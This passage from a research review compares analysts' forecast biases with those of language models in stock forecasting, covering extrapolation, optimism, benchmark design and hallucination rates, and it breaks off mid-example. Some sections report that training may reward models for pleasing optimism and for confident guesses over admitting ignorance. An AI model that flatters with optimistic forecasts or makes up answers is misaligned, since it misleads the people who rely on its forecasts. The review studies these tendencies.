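The analyst's forecast minus the statistical forecast is $F - m = i + b$, which mixes private information with bias. The analyst's forecast minus the outcome is $F - y = b - u$, which mixes bias with luck. Luck averages out over many forecasts, so the second difference can reveal bias with enough data.

Grinblatt and colleagues used the second comparison. They identified facts that had predicted analysts' past errors, such as last year's error, disagreement among analysts, recent returns and credit rating, and used them to predict the bias in later forecasts. Among the fifth of companies that were hardest to value, stocks with the least predicted optimism beat those with the most by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points a month, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. For companies that were easier to value, predicted bias didn't predict abnormal returns.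 Grinblatt and colleagues think that investors believe analysts when they have little other information, and that prices correct as news arrives.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues instead built a better statistical forecast using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits companies into groups, for example by past earnings or share price, and predicts that a company will earn the average for its group. The inputs included 67 financial ratios, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were the most important input, which suggests that they contain private information the other data lack, and including them lets the benchmark use some of it. The benchmark's average error was almost zero for quarterly forecasts, under 3 cents a share one year ahead and under half a cent two years ahead.

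However, the random forest can't distinguish a well-informed analyst from a biased one using a single high forecast, and can only learn how much weight to give such forecasts in general. For this reason, Gao, Ma and Yuan criticise measures based on the gap between an analyst's forecast and a statistical one. When they tested this older approach, the stocks with the most optimistic forecasts underperformed those with the least optimistic by only 0.15 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had reported a difference of 1.46 points, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the benchmark.

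If the outcome is nearly unpredictable, $m$ is almost the same for every stock. If private information doesn't help either, $i$ is close to zero, so $F - m$ is almost entirely bias. For human analysts, though, $i$ isn't quite zero.

Loudis shows this by splitting the returns implied by target prices into three parts. The first is the return that public information supports. The second, which he calls bias, is the analysts' error that the same information predicts. He calls the rest information, although it also contains noise. When the information part was one standard deviation higher, the share price rose by an extra 5 percentage points in the announcement month and by about one more point over the following year. When the bias part was one standard deviation higher, the price rose by an extra 1 point but fell back within three to six months. The published version, *Stock Price Reactions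 to the Information and Bias in Analyst-Expected Returns* (2024), reaches the same conclusion and reports the reversal after about three months.

A price can rise just because investors believe an analyst, so the jump when a target is announced doesn't prove foresight. The continued rise afterwards is better evidence that analysts knew something useful. But besides being too optimistic, their targets differ far too much from one stock to another. When analysts expected one stock to return one percentage point more than another in a month, it returned only 0.14 points more on average. Shrinking the differences between their forecasts to about a seventh of their size would have corrected this.

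Michel and Pandes questioned whether unusually high earnings forecasts are a sign of optimism. They compared each forecast with the average of all forecasts for the same company and year over that month and the two months before it, then divided the gap by the standard deviation of those forecasts. They averaged the results across analysts to give each company a monthly score, similar to those other researchers had used to measure optimism. The consensus forecast was almost 30% more accurate for companies in the highest fifth of scores than for those in the lowest, and shares in the highest fifth returned 11.2 percentage points more a year. Among the hardest-to-value companies, the difference in returns was 16.1 to 22.6 points, depending on the measure of uncertainty.

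Michel and Pandes conclude that high forecasts mostly reflect skill. Some of that skill may have depended on access, because the difference in returns was 6.7 points smaller after Regulation FD. But their method can't detect optimism that all analysts share, since subtracting the average forecast removes it. A high score also often means analysts have just raised their forecasts after good news. If investors react slowly to that news, the share price keeps rising even if analysts have no special insight. The study is strong evidence against calling a forecaster optimistic just for being above average, but much weaker evidence that analysts as a group are unbiased.

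### What carries over to language models

A language model may repeat analysts' optimism because it has learned from text by people with incentives to be optimistic, such as earning commissions and keeping access to company managers, even though those incentives don't apply to it directly. If the people who rate its answers during training prefer encouraging ones, training could also reward optimism, much as managers do with analysts. Either kind of optimism would count as a disposition of the model, even though it began with someone else's incentives.

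Slow reaction to news is less likely to cause the same error in forecasts of stock returns. Bad news usually means an earnings forecast should come down, but the share price has often fallen already, so the best forecast of next month's return may hardly change. A model that ignores last week's bad news could therefore badly overestimate earnings and still give close to the best forecast of returns.

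The problem of selective coverage does carry over to models if they can decline to answer. A model that says "hold" whenever it is doubtful about a stock will look optimistic for the same reason as an analyst who stops covering companies with poor prospects. This is another reason to require an answer for every stock.

Researchers studying analysts also had to compare different companies, and the less predictable ones tended to have lower earnings. With an AI model, a tester can keep the company fixed and change only the forecast horizon or the amount of information in the prompt. The tester can also change the incentive, for instance by adding a sentence saying the company's managers will read the forecast. If the AI model is optimistic only when the prompt contains that sentence, and more so at longer horizons, it behaves like the analysts Lim modeled. If it is equally optimistic without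 the sentence, the incentive to please managers probably doesn't explain its optimism.

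## How language models forecast stock returns

In most published tests, language models overestimate either stocks' returns or how often stocks rise. They also tend to expect recent trends to continue. Human forecasters make both mistakes too. Many of the tests don't separate these habits from forecasting skill, and only some compare several models on the same questions.

### Forecasts from past returns alone

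Giving a model only past returns limits the role of skill. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now several generations old. They picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks of different sizes for each month. For each of the 500 cases, they showed GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns, without names or dates, and asked what return it expected next month. They also asked for a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it.

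The average forecast in the 485 usable answers was 2.0% a month. That is about 0.6 percentage points above the average return in the prompts (1.38%) and 0.9 points above the average return that followed (1.12%). The first difference is statistically significant, but the second isn't (p = 0.11) because returns in a single month are so noisy. Chen and colleagues report that the second difference was highly significant in earlier runs with 10,000 prompts.

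Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have learned that expected returns shouldn't be negative, and they count this as part of its upward bias. But an unbiased forecaster would rarely predict a negative return either, because a poor average over ten years is mostly bad luck. For the same reason, a sensible forecaster would predict more than the past average for stocks that have done badly. It would also predict less than the past average for stocks that have done very well, but GPT-4o didn't, and its forecasts were too high across the whole range.

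The optimism was much greater over a longer period. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave a mean answer of 4.11%. An investment growing at that rate would gain about 62% a year and be worth roughly 125 times its original value after ten years.

The range between GPT-4o's low and high figures should have contained 80% of the actual returns, but it contained only 69%. Returns were above the high figure 19% of the time and below the low figure 11% of the time. Although GPT-4o overestimated the average return, it underestimated the chance of a large gain, so a tester who had asked only for the high figure would have called it pessimistic.

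How the tester displays past returns can also reverse the result. In a further experiment, GPT-4o made forecasts from a chart of the last 12 months. Its forecasts were above the past average when the chart showed returns as bars, and below it when the chart showed prices as a line. The difference was 1.76 percentage points, nearly three times the original gap between forecasts and past returns. Asking for next month's price instead of its return made little difference. A tilt measured with one kind of display may therefore be due more to the display than to the model.

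### Expecting trends to continue

A ranking task removes the effect of general optimism, because a model that ranks ten stocks can't put them all at the top. Forcerank was a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the coming week. Chen and colleagues took 1,283 of its contests from 2016 and 2017, gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weekly returns for each stock, again without names, and asked it to rank them in the same way. They then used regressions to find which weeks' returns had influenced its rankings.

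If a stock's return in the latest week was one percentage point higher, GPT-4o ranked it 0.39 places higher on average, compared with 0.13 places for the human contestants. Earlier weeks affected GPT-4o's ranking far less, and its ranking almost matched the latest week's. The stocks' ranks over the past 12 weeks explained 84% of the variation in its answers.

The actual returns didn't follow this pattern. Past weekly returns explained about 1% of the variation in the next week's returns, and returns from two to four weeks earlier tended to reverse slightly. The part of GPT-4o's forecasts that came from extrapolation was negatively related to the returns that followed.

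A forecaster asked for a ranking has to order the stocks even if they all seem equally promising, and when the prompt contains only returns, last week's return is an obvious thing to sort by. The 84% therefore doesn't measure the model's confidence in the trend. However, GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its rankings was 73%, which is hard to justify on a task this unpredictable.

This habit doesn't seem specific to stocks. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows, GPT-4o extrapolated just as much. They also simulated 12 months of market returns with different degrees of persistence, ranging from series where a good month was usually followed by another good one to series where it was usually followed by a bad one. GPT-4o put almost the same weight on the latest month at these two extremes, 6.6 and 5.9 respectively. For the alternating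 returns, this is partly a failure of competence, because the model could have used the pattern in the numbers. But the weight was still 6.4 when the returns had no persistence, and so no pattern to find.

Memory of the outcomes probably doesn't explain the weight GPT-4o put on the latest week's returns. In simulated contests, that weight was 25.6 for returns from after the model's training data ended, compared with 23.3 for the months before.

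Other models extrapolate too. Chen and colleagues gave several models 12 months of returns on the S&P 500 index and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The answers from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.74 with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models might still disagree about individual stocks, and one could always be more bullish than another even if their answers rise and fall together.

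### Correcting the forecasts

Telling GPT-4o to avoid these mistakes helped only a little. Chen and colleagues tried asking it to think step by step, apply a suitable statistical model, and avoid human biases. The most effective prompt summarised research on how investors extrapolate, and it cut the weight on the latest month's market return by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21. GPT-4o remained optimistic under every prompt they tried on the 500 stock cases, with average forecasts 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the past average.

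When asked which biases affect investors who use past returns, GPT-4o listed extrapolation and overconfidence, so it had the relevant knowledge. In a January 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Clifton Green, one of the four researchers, concluded that an effective remedy would probably have to change the model itself.

Gao, Jiang and Yan, who developed the test for look-ahead bias, tried this in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026). They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 12 months of returns on companies in the S&P 500 and asked for the next month's return. If the latest month's return was 10 percentage points higher, the forecast was 3.9 points higher. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated, rational investor made this slightly worse, raising the difference to 4.3 points.

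They then trained a small set of added parameters on examples from 2001 to 2011, each pairing a return history with the return that followed, and tested the model on data from 2016 to 2024. After training, the model's forecasts shifted from extrapolation to reversal, with a return 10 points higher in the latest month *lowering* the forecast by 1.2 points. This may be an overcorrection, since short-term reversal among large companies has been weak in recent decades. The experiment shows that training can change the model's tendency to extrapolate, but not that the new forecasts are unbiased.

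Their other experiment has a clearer benchmark, because Gao and colleagues generated the data themselves with the process

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. With $\rho = 0$, each value is unrelated to the one before, and with $\rho = 1$, each value is the previous one plus noise. The model forecast every value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. If it reacted to new values correctly, the change between its two forecasts wouldn't predict its final error. In fact, when Qwen raised a forecast by 10 units, the outcome was on average 4.6 units lower relative to the new forecast with $\rho = 0$, and 2.6 units lower with $\rho = 1$. People in an earlier version of the experiment had also overreacted most when the series was least persistent.

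Part of this could be random variation in the answers. If a forecast happens to be too high, the upward revision is larger and the outcome is more likely to fall below the forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't systematically overreact. But after the model was trained on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically best forecasts as answers, the figures fell to between 0.3 and 0.7 units and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The task therefore didn't make the original model's errors unavoidable.

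### Forecasts with news and research tools

Models that can look up prices and read news also lean towards predicting gains. In tests by Guo and colleagues, three leading models predicted gains in 69% to 70% of tasks, although only 51% of the stocks rose. But the researchers had filtered out the least predictable tasks, keeping only 130 of 412 candidates from March to June 2026.

Results on all 412 tasks roughly show how much the filter mattered. Guo and colleagues score forecasts from 0 to 100. A forecast in the wrong direction gets 0, and one in the right direction gets a higher score if its predicted size is also close.

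| | 130 filtered tasks | All 412 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

For comparison, Guo and colleagues took a model they had trained and shuffled its forecasts among tasks with the same horizon, so most forecasts went to the wrong stock. The shuffled forecasts still scored 28.3 on the filtered tasks from all three test periods, partly because the trained model made larger predictions. The leading models' scores on all 412 tasks are therefore compatible with little or no skill at predicting direction. This makes the full set much better for measuring tilt, but Guo and colleagues report the share of predicted gains only for filtered tasks.

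Some of the outcomes may also have been in the leading models' training data. The test questions start in May 2025, and the three models came out between June and August 2026. Their scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first test period to the last, while a simple momentum rule scored about the same throughout. This pattern would be expected if the models remembered some of the earlier outcomes. But memory is unlikely to explain their tendency to predict gains, because the two smaller Qwen3 models came out before the first test question and predicted gains even more often.

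Guo and colleagues also criticise the models for predicting moves that were too small. GPT-5.6's typical forecast was 0.39 times the size of the actual return. Under squared-error scoring, that ratio would suit a forecaster who gets the direction right about 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 was right 78% of the time on the filtered tasks, so its forecasts there were too small. On ordinary monthly returns, where the best ratio is about 0.06, they would be far too large. Whether the same behaviour looks cautious or overconfident therefore depends on how the tester selects the tasks.

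Training reduced how often the smaller models predicted gains, to 55% and 54%. The models may have lost a bias or become better at recognising bad news, or they may simply have learned that 54% of the stocks in the training examples rose. Their higher scores don't show which explanation is right, because about four-fifths of the improvement came from predicting the size of moves more accurately.

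### Live calls

Zhang's live record avoids the problem of memory. Buys made up 98% of Claude's calls, 92% of Gemini's and 73% of DeepSeek's. These differences are large but hard to interpret because the "hold" answers are missing.

The published figures include about 3,400 combinations of stock and day with a known outcome. Claude made a Buy or Sell call on about 26% of these, Gemini on 16% and DeepSeek on 18%. In the rest, the model answered "hold" or no answer was recorded. If each model had been forced to choose and had said Buy in half of those remaining cases, Buys would make up about 63% of all answers for Claude, 57% for Gemini and 55% for DeepSeek. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek would shrink from 25 points to about 8. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how the models would have split those cases, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

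Zhang also reports that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.96, and calculates that their votes were worth only 1.03 independent votes. This sounds as if the models reason almost identically, but near-unanimous Buys produce such a correlation automatically. Suppose two models have the same accuracy $p$ and give different answers on a share $d$ of the stocks. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the correlation of their errors has to be

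$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

In calm markets, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek disagreed on only two of the 100 stocks that they all made predictions for and that had a known outcome. Each time, one model differed from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagreed. The average pair therefore disagreed on 1.3% of the stocks. With an accuracy of 62%, the formula gives a correlation of 0.97, the same as Zhang's figure for calm markets.

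Models that shared only a tendency to output Buy would also make highly correlated errors. If two models each output Buy at random 98% of the time, and 60% of stocks rose, their errors would have a correlation of 0.92. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that the models' overall shares of Buys would produce by chance, averaged 0.64. This suggests that the models partly agreed on when to sell, but the figure depends on a handful of Sells.

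The difference between DeepSeek and the others may also involve skill. DeepSeek's share of Buys was 82% in calm markets and 68% after the market had fallen, while Claude's was close to 100% in both. The Nasdaq-100 also tended to do worse in the month after DeepSeek issued more Sells, even after Zhang controlled for the index's recent return, so DeepSeek may have been doing more than extrapolating from recent falls. Zhang calls this result borderline. It came from one of six regressions, with a median of four DeepSeek calls a day.

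These results all come from the trading system of a single author, Zhang, who chose the 24 stocks, mostly technology companies, and added nine of them during the study. The study period included one major sell-off. An earlier live comparison of the same three models also found that they differed much more in how often they bought than in accuracy, but Zhang ran that comparison too.

Other live comparisons focus on performance. *PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could predict the prices of 110 US stocks 3, 5 and 10 trading days ahead, using data up to early November 2025. On average, the models got the direction right 60% of the time over three days, 53% over five and 51% over ten.

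Individual models' results were less steady. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70% over three days to 46% over ten, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 54% to 59%. Because all the forecasts started from the same point, these changes need not reflect skill. A model that predicted a rise for every stock would score 70% and then 46% if those were the shares of stocks that had risen by each date. Without knowing how often Claude predicted a rise, a tester can't tell whether it was skilful over three days or tended to predict the direction the market happened to take.

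Liang and colleagues say that trading contests rank models by returns but leave the reasons for good and bad decisions unclear. They mention Alpha Arena, where models trade cryptocurrencies, and AI-Trader and LiveTradeBench, which include stocks.

### Sectors, company size and momentum

The best comparison of leanings between models uses artificial evidence instead of real forecasts. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 stocks. Another version of their study, presented at a finance conference in November 2025, keeps the sign of each model's preference, so scores run from −1 (always sold) to +1 (always bought).

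| | Technology | Consumer staples | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama4-Scout | +0.91 | +0.74 | +0.89 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.92 | +0.65 | +0.87 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.52 | +0.27 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.16 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Mistral Small | +0.38 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.13 | −0.23 | +0.09 | −0.16 |

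All six models preferred technology companies to makers of consumer staples such as food and household goods, and large companies to small ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that models favour companies that appear more often in their training data. But all 427 companies had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years, so the preferences may also reflect information in the training data that many of them had done well. The arguments, which a language model wrote, may also have been stronger for famous companies.

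Buy rates differ more between models than between sectors. For technology companies, Llama4-Scout's score means that it bought about 96% of the time, while GPT-4.1 bought about 57% of the time. For consumer staples, the figures were 87% and 39%. This comparison avoids the problem of having no hold option, because every model had to choose between buying and selling and saw the same kind of evidence about the same stocks.

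Lee and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence, which helps to show how firm a preference is. When all the evidence opposed a model's preference, the model nearly always changed its decision. But when models were given three arguments against the preference and two for it, they often kept their original choice. Llama4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences for buying, were especially unlikely to change. This test is closer to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for than a single average is, because it shows how behaviour changes with a condition the tester controls.

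Lee and colleagues gave models arguments that a recent trend would continue (momentum) and opposing arguments that it would reverse. They used each view equally often to support buying and selling. All six models favoured reversal, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only slightly. This seems to contradict the evidence from Chen and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues that models expect trends to continue.

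One possible explanation is that the models learned from financial writing not to chase trends, and apply this lesson when they read an argument but not when they continue a series of numbers. The arguments for reversal may also have been better written. In either case, a tester who used only one format would be wrong about which way the models lean in the other.

### Shared leanings and differences between models

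Researchers found three tendencies in nearly every model they tested for each one: predicting too many gains, extrapolating from past returns and preferring large technology companies. These shared tendencies may be real dispositions, and they matter to anyone who relies on the forecasts, but they don't show how one model's disposition differs from another's. They are also the findings most vulnerable to a mistake in the test, because a wrong benchmark answer, a slightly more persuasive set of arguments or a suggestive chart could push every model in the same direction.

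Comparing models on identical questions removes much of this problem. If the benchmark answer is wrong by 10 percentage points, the error is the same for both models and doesn't change the gap between them. A flaw in the arguments won't cancel out as completely, because one model may respond to good writing more than another. But it would have to affect the models very differently to produce the gap between Llama4-Scout and GPT-4.1.

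By this standard, the three leading models that Guo and colleagues tested hardly differ. They predicted gains at rates within one percentage point of each other, and each rate has a standard error of about two points. We can't tell from the hit rates in *PriceSeer* whether its models differed in how often they predicted a rise. Zhang's record contains larger differences, but they depend on the missing holds. Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models differ in disposition, although they tested models from 2025 and used invented arguments.

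Even those differences may not carry over to another task. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two models most inclined to buy in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, but DeepSeek was by far the most inclined to sell of the three models Zhang tested. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different kinds of evidence and probably different versions of the model, but calling DeepSeek bullish would have been wrong in Zhang's setting.

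## Recognising unpredictability as a skill

On a near-unpredictable task, a forecaster can easily do much worse than a constant guess. Someone who knows that monthly stock returns are close to random will put the chance of a rise near the base rate for every stock. Someone who doesn't know this may read too much into a cheerful press release and give answers that vary from stock to stock for no good reason. If two models differ because one is better at recognising unpredictability, the difference comes from competence, which contradicts the third premise of the argument.

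The Brier score shows how much this can matter. If every stock has the same chance $p$ of rising, and a model reports probabilities $r$ with average $\bar r$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (\bar r - p)^2 + \text{Var}(r).$$

The second term is the square of the tilt, and the third is the penalty for varying the answers. With $p = 0.51$, a model that always answers 51% has an expected penalty of 0.25. A model that answers 31% for a random half of the stocks and 71% for the rest has no tilt, but its penalty is 0.29. On 400 stocks, that difference is about four times its standard error if the outcomes are independent. Scores can therefore rank models even when nobody can predict the outcomes, and the ranking will mostly reflect how little each model varies its answers.

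Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real prices in *LEAF*, a forecasting benchmark that gives models recent news along with past data. For large US companies' share prices three days ahead, repeating the last price gave an average error of 2.54%, and no model did better. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest, with 2.61%. News made Gemini 3.1 Pro's price forecasts slightly worse, raising its error from 2.75% to 2.87%.

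### Larger models and random series

Some of this skill seems to grow with model size. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. The models came from four families, each with a large, a smaller and an older model. Ten questions were about beliefs, including the gambler's fallacy (thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely). The other six were about preferences, such as loss aversion. For these six, an answer counted as rational if it fitted expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Each model answered each question 100 times.

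The table gives the change in the probability of a rational answer, in percentage points.

| | Belief questions | Preference questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models compared with older ones | +41 | −23 |
| Larger models compared with smaller ones | +24 | −33 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, usually gave the rational answer to all ten belief questions. Its smaller version did so for five and its predecessor for two.

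In a second experiment, Bini and colleagues generated new series of numbers, so the models could not have learned the answers from their training data. The larger models may have done that in the first experiment, because many of its questions are famous. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. The persistence of the series ranged from 0 to 1, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen. For the next value, the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied roughly the right persistence. Those of the smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low.

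This is strong evidence for the objection, because a series with no persistence is an unpredictable task, and whether a model extrapolated from it depended on the model's size. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o in most of their experiments on extrapolation from stock returns. A tester who compared GPT-4o with GPT-4 and attributed the difference to disposition might actually be measuring how well each model recognises noise.

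However, the skill doesn't simply rise with general ability. GPT-4o scored 88.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly higher than GPT-4's 86.5. The three large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, or when the prompt included more information about the process behind the numbers. A forecaster who understands randomness well shouldn't do worse after learning how the series works.

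The results on the preference questions suggest that more capable models won't necessarily have weaker dispositions. A stock forecast depends partly on the model's loss function, which is a kind of preference. If the pattern in the table holds for forecasts, a more capable model could have more accurate beliefs about returns and still skew its answers as people do. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this. The evidence is also limited to six questions and models from 2022 to 2024, so it may not predict how current models will behave.

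### Knowing which stocks are predictable

A skilled forecaster should also recognise the few cases where evidence does help. Tan and colleagues asked models to sort stocks into five levels by how predictable they seemed, then checked how often the models correctly predicted a rise, a fall or little change. When the models were given news, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on one-day forecasts for large companies rose from 35% at the least predictable level to 52% at the most predictable, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 34% to 43%. Without news, both models were less accurate at the most predictable level than at the least predictable.

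Tan and colleagues conclude that models need news to make reliable high-confidence predictions, but their results for mid-sized companies don't fully support this. On three-month forecasts from prices alone, accuracy rose from 36% at the lowest confidence level to 47% at the highest for Gemini, and from 27% to 76% for Claude. However, the forecasts started about a month apart, so their periods overlapped, and a few long price trends could have produced much of the increase.

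Models that can identify predictable stocks should make bolder forecasts for them, so a difference in boldness can reflect skill. But cautious-looking answers don't always show that a model can recognise uncertainty. In another LEAF test, models chose among five ranges for mid-sized companies' returns over three or six months. The table shows the percentage of answers in each range when the models had news.

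| | Up over 15% | Up 5–15% | Within 5% | Down 5–15% | Down over 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual returns | 43.7 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 36.1 | 5.3 |

Tan and colleagues describe the models as conservative. Staying near the middle is right when forecasting the expected return, because the best forecasts of unpredictable returns are small, but this test asked which range the return would fall in. If returns are normally distributed with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 40%, there is a 40% chance of a gain above 15% and only a 10% chance of a return within 5% of zero. A forecaster with no information about individual stocks should therefore always choose the top range. Claude almost never did, so it either underestimated how much these shares move or answered as if the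 question were about the average.

### Guessing without knowledge

Tests of factual knowledge also measure whether models recognise the limits of what they know. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% at high effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

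This gap could come from a difference in willingness to guess, in self-knowledge, or in both. Suppose a model answers whenever its feeling of knowing exceeds some threshold. In the terms of signal detection theory, its hallucination rate is then roughly a false-alarm rate, and its hit rate is the share it answers of the questions it would get right. Two models with equally good self-knowledge (a $d'$ of 2) could have hallucination rates of 59% and 4% just because they use different thresholds. The first would answer about 99% of the questions it knew, and the second about 60%. But if both models answered 90% of the questions they knew, the same two hallucination rates would imply a large difference in self-knowledge, with a $d'$ of about 1.1 for the first and 3.0 for the second.

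Knowing more facts doesn't seem to stop models from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. That rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%, which a model can achieve by declining most questions.

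Training may also dispose models to guess. Kong and colleagues argue that it rewards confident, specific answers more than admissions of ignorance, and cite work showing that penalising models for not answering pushes them to make things up. Developers may be able to change this. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's earlier model led the original test mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high. In version 1.1 of the test, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates. Google may have made its models more willing to decline or better at telling when they don't know, but the published rates don't show which.

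### Whether the direction of a lean escapes the objection

A model that doesn't realise returns are unpredictable might be too bullish about some stocks and too bearish about others. It might also give ranges that are too narrow, as GPT-4o did in Chen and colleagues' tests. These errors affect how far its answers spread from the base rate, but neither they nor a readiness to guess would explain why its forecasts are too high on average. A consistent lean towards gains is therefore better evidence of disposition than the size of the forecasts or the model's confidence.

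In the LEAF table, both models underused the extreme ranges, but Claude predicted a gain of more than 5% in 69% of cases and a loss of more than 5% in 8%. Gemini predicted such gains in 36% and such losses in 41%. Shared caution can't explain why they leaned in opposite directions. Gemini may have read the news better, since it was right 49% of the time and Claude 29% in a related six-month test with three possible answers. But Gemini's lean could also have suited the market over that period.

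Self-knowledge can still affect how large a tilt looks. Suppose two models read every company's prospects 20 percentage points too favourably, and the base rate is 51%. One gives its reading full weight and reports an average probability of 71%. The other gives its reading a tenth of the weight, which better reflects how little such readings predict, and reports 53%. The same bias produces tilts of 20 points and 2 points, so comparing their sizes would mostly rank the models by self-knowledge.

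"Up" and "down" calls can make this problem worse. Suppose a model's probabilities that stocks will rise are normally distributed, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If the model calls "up" whenever the probability is above 50%, it will do so for 54% of the stocks. If it then learns that returns are unpredictable and cuts the standard deviation to 2 points, it will call "up" for 84%. It will look far more bullish even though its average probability hasn't changed. The reply to the objection therefore works best with average probabilities. Supplying the base rate would help to show whether a remaining tilt comes from not knowing it.

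### A lean caused by missing news

Gaps in a model's training data can also bias its answers in one direction. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 for the share prices and earnings of 4,978 Chinese companies at the end of 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were also higher, and its errors were larger on both measures.

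Cao and colleagues trace this apparent difference in optimism mainly to news coverage. Chinese media published about 27 articles per company over the study period, compared with fewer than two in US media, and the Chinese coverage was more negative. When the researchers added summaries of the Chinese news to both models' prompts, ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan relative to DeepSeek's, which barely changed. The remaining gap of −0.8 yuan was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models also did not differ significantly on 5,844 US companies.

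Ignorance can therefore produce a tilt in one direction, so the reply fails if the models don't have the same information. The prompts were the same, but they contained only each company's name and ticker, so the models had to rely on memory for everything else. In a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, the economist Bohui Zhang (2026) calculates that DeepSeek's average price error was about 8.8 yuan, nearly half the average share price. An error that large suggests that the models often didn't know what the shares were worth to begin with. Forecasting a price from memory is not a near-unpredictable task, because someone who knows the current price has a large advantage.

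Asking for the return from a stated price would remove that advantage, but perhaps not the tilt. A model exposed to last year's bad news might still make gloomier forecasts than one that wasn't, even if the share price already reflects the news. When returns are nearly unpredictable, extra information won't improve forecasts much, but it may still affect them. To rule out this explanation, a tester has to give every model the same news and check that the tilt remains.

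Missing news may not fully explain this case either. Asking in Mandarin gave the models no new facts about the companies, yet it reduced the price gap from 2.4 to 1.5 yuan. ChatGPT may have been trained on some of the Chinese news but retrieved it less readily when asked in English. Bohui Zhang also points out that the study used a single forecast date and one pair of models, so it can't show that American models in general make more optimistic forecasts for Chinese companies.

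To check for a built-in difference between the two models, Cao and colleagues also asked them about 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which neither model could know anything about. The researchers found no significant gap between the forecasts, but 100 companies may be too few to detect one. If the forecasts varied as much as those for real companies, with a standard deviation of about 16 yuan, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.3 yuan, nearly as large as the original difference.

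The most useful clue is that the gap between the two models' forecasts changed direction. Cao and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for companies whose bad news appeared almost only in Chinese media, but about 0.7 yuan lower for companies whose good news did. A general disposition towards optimism should raise ChatGPT's forecasts in both groups.

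## Other ways to hold competence constant

Near-unpredictable tasks don't hold competence perfectly constant, because some models are better than others at recognising unpredictability. Evaluators have at least four alternatives. They can ask questions easy enough for any model to answer correctly, ask separately about an outcome and its opposite, remove the evidence from the question, or use statistics to separate skill from bias on predictable tasks.

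### Questions that every model could answer

If a question needs almost no ability, a wrong answer probably reflects a preference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 1,400 such questions. One asks which of three sources a researcher should apply to for funding:

- Source A pays $500 for certain.
- Source B pays $400 for certain.
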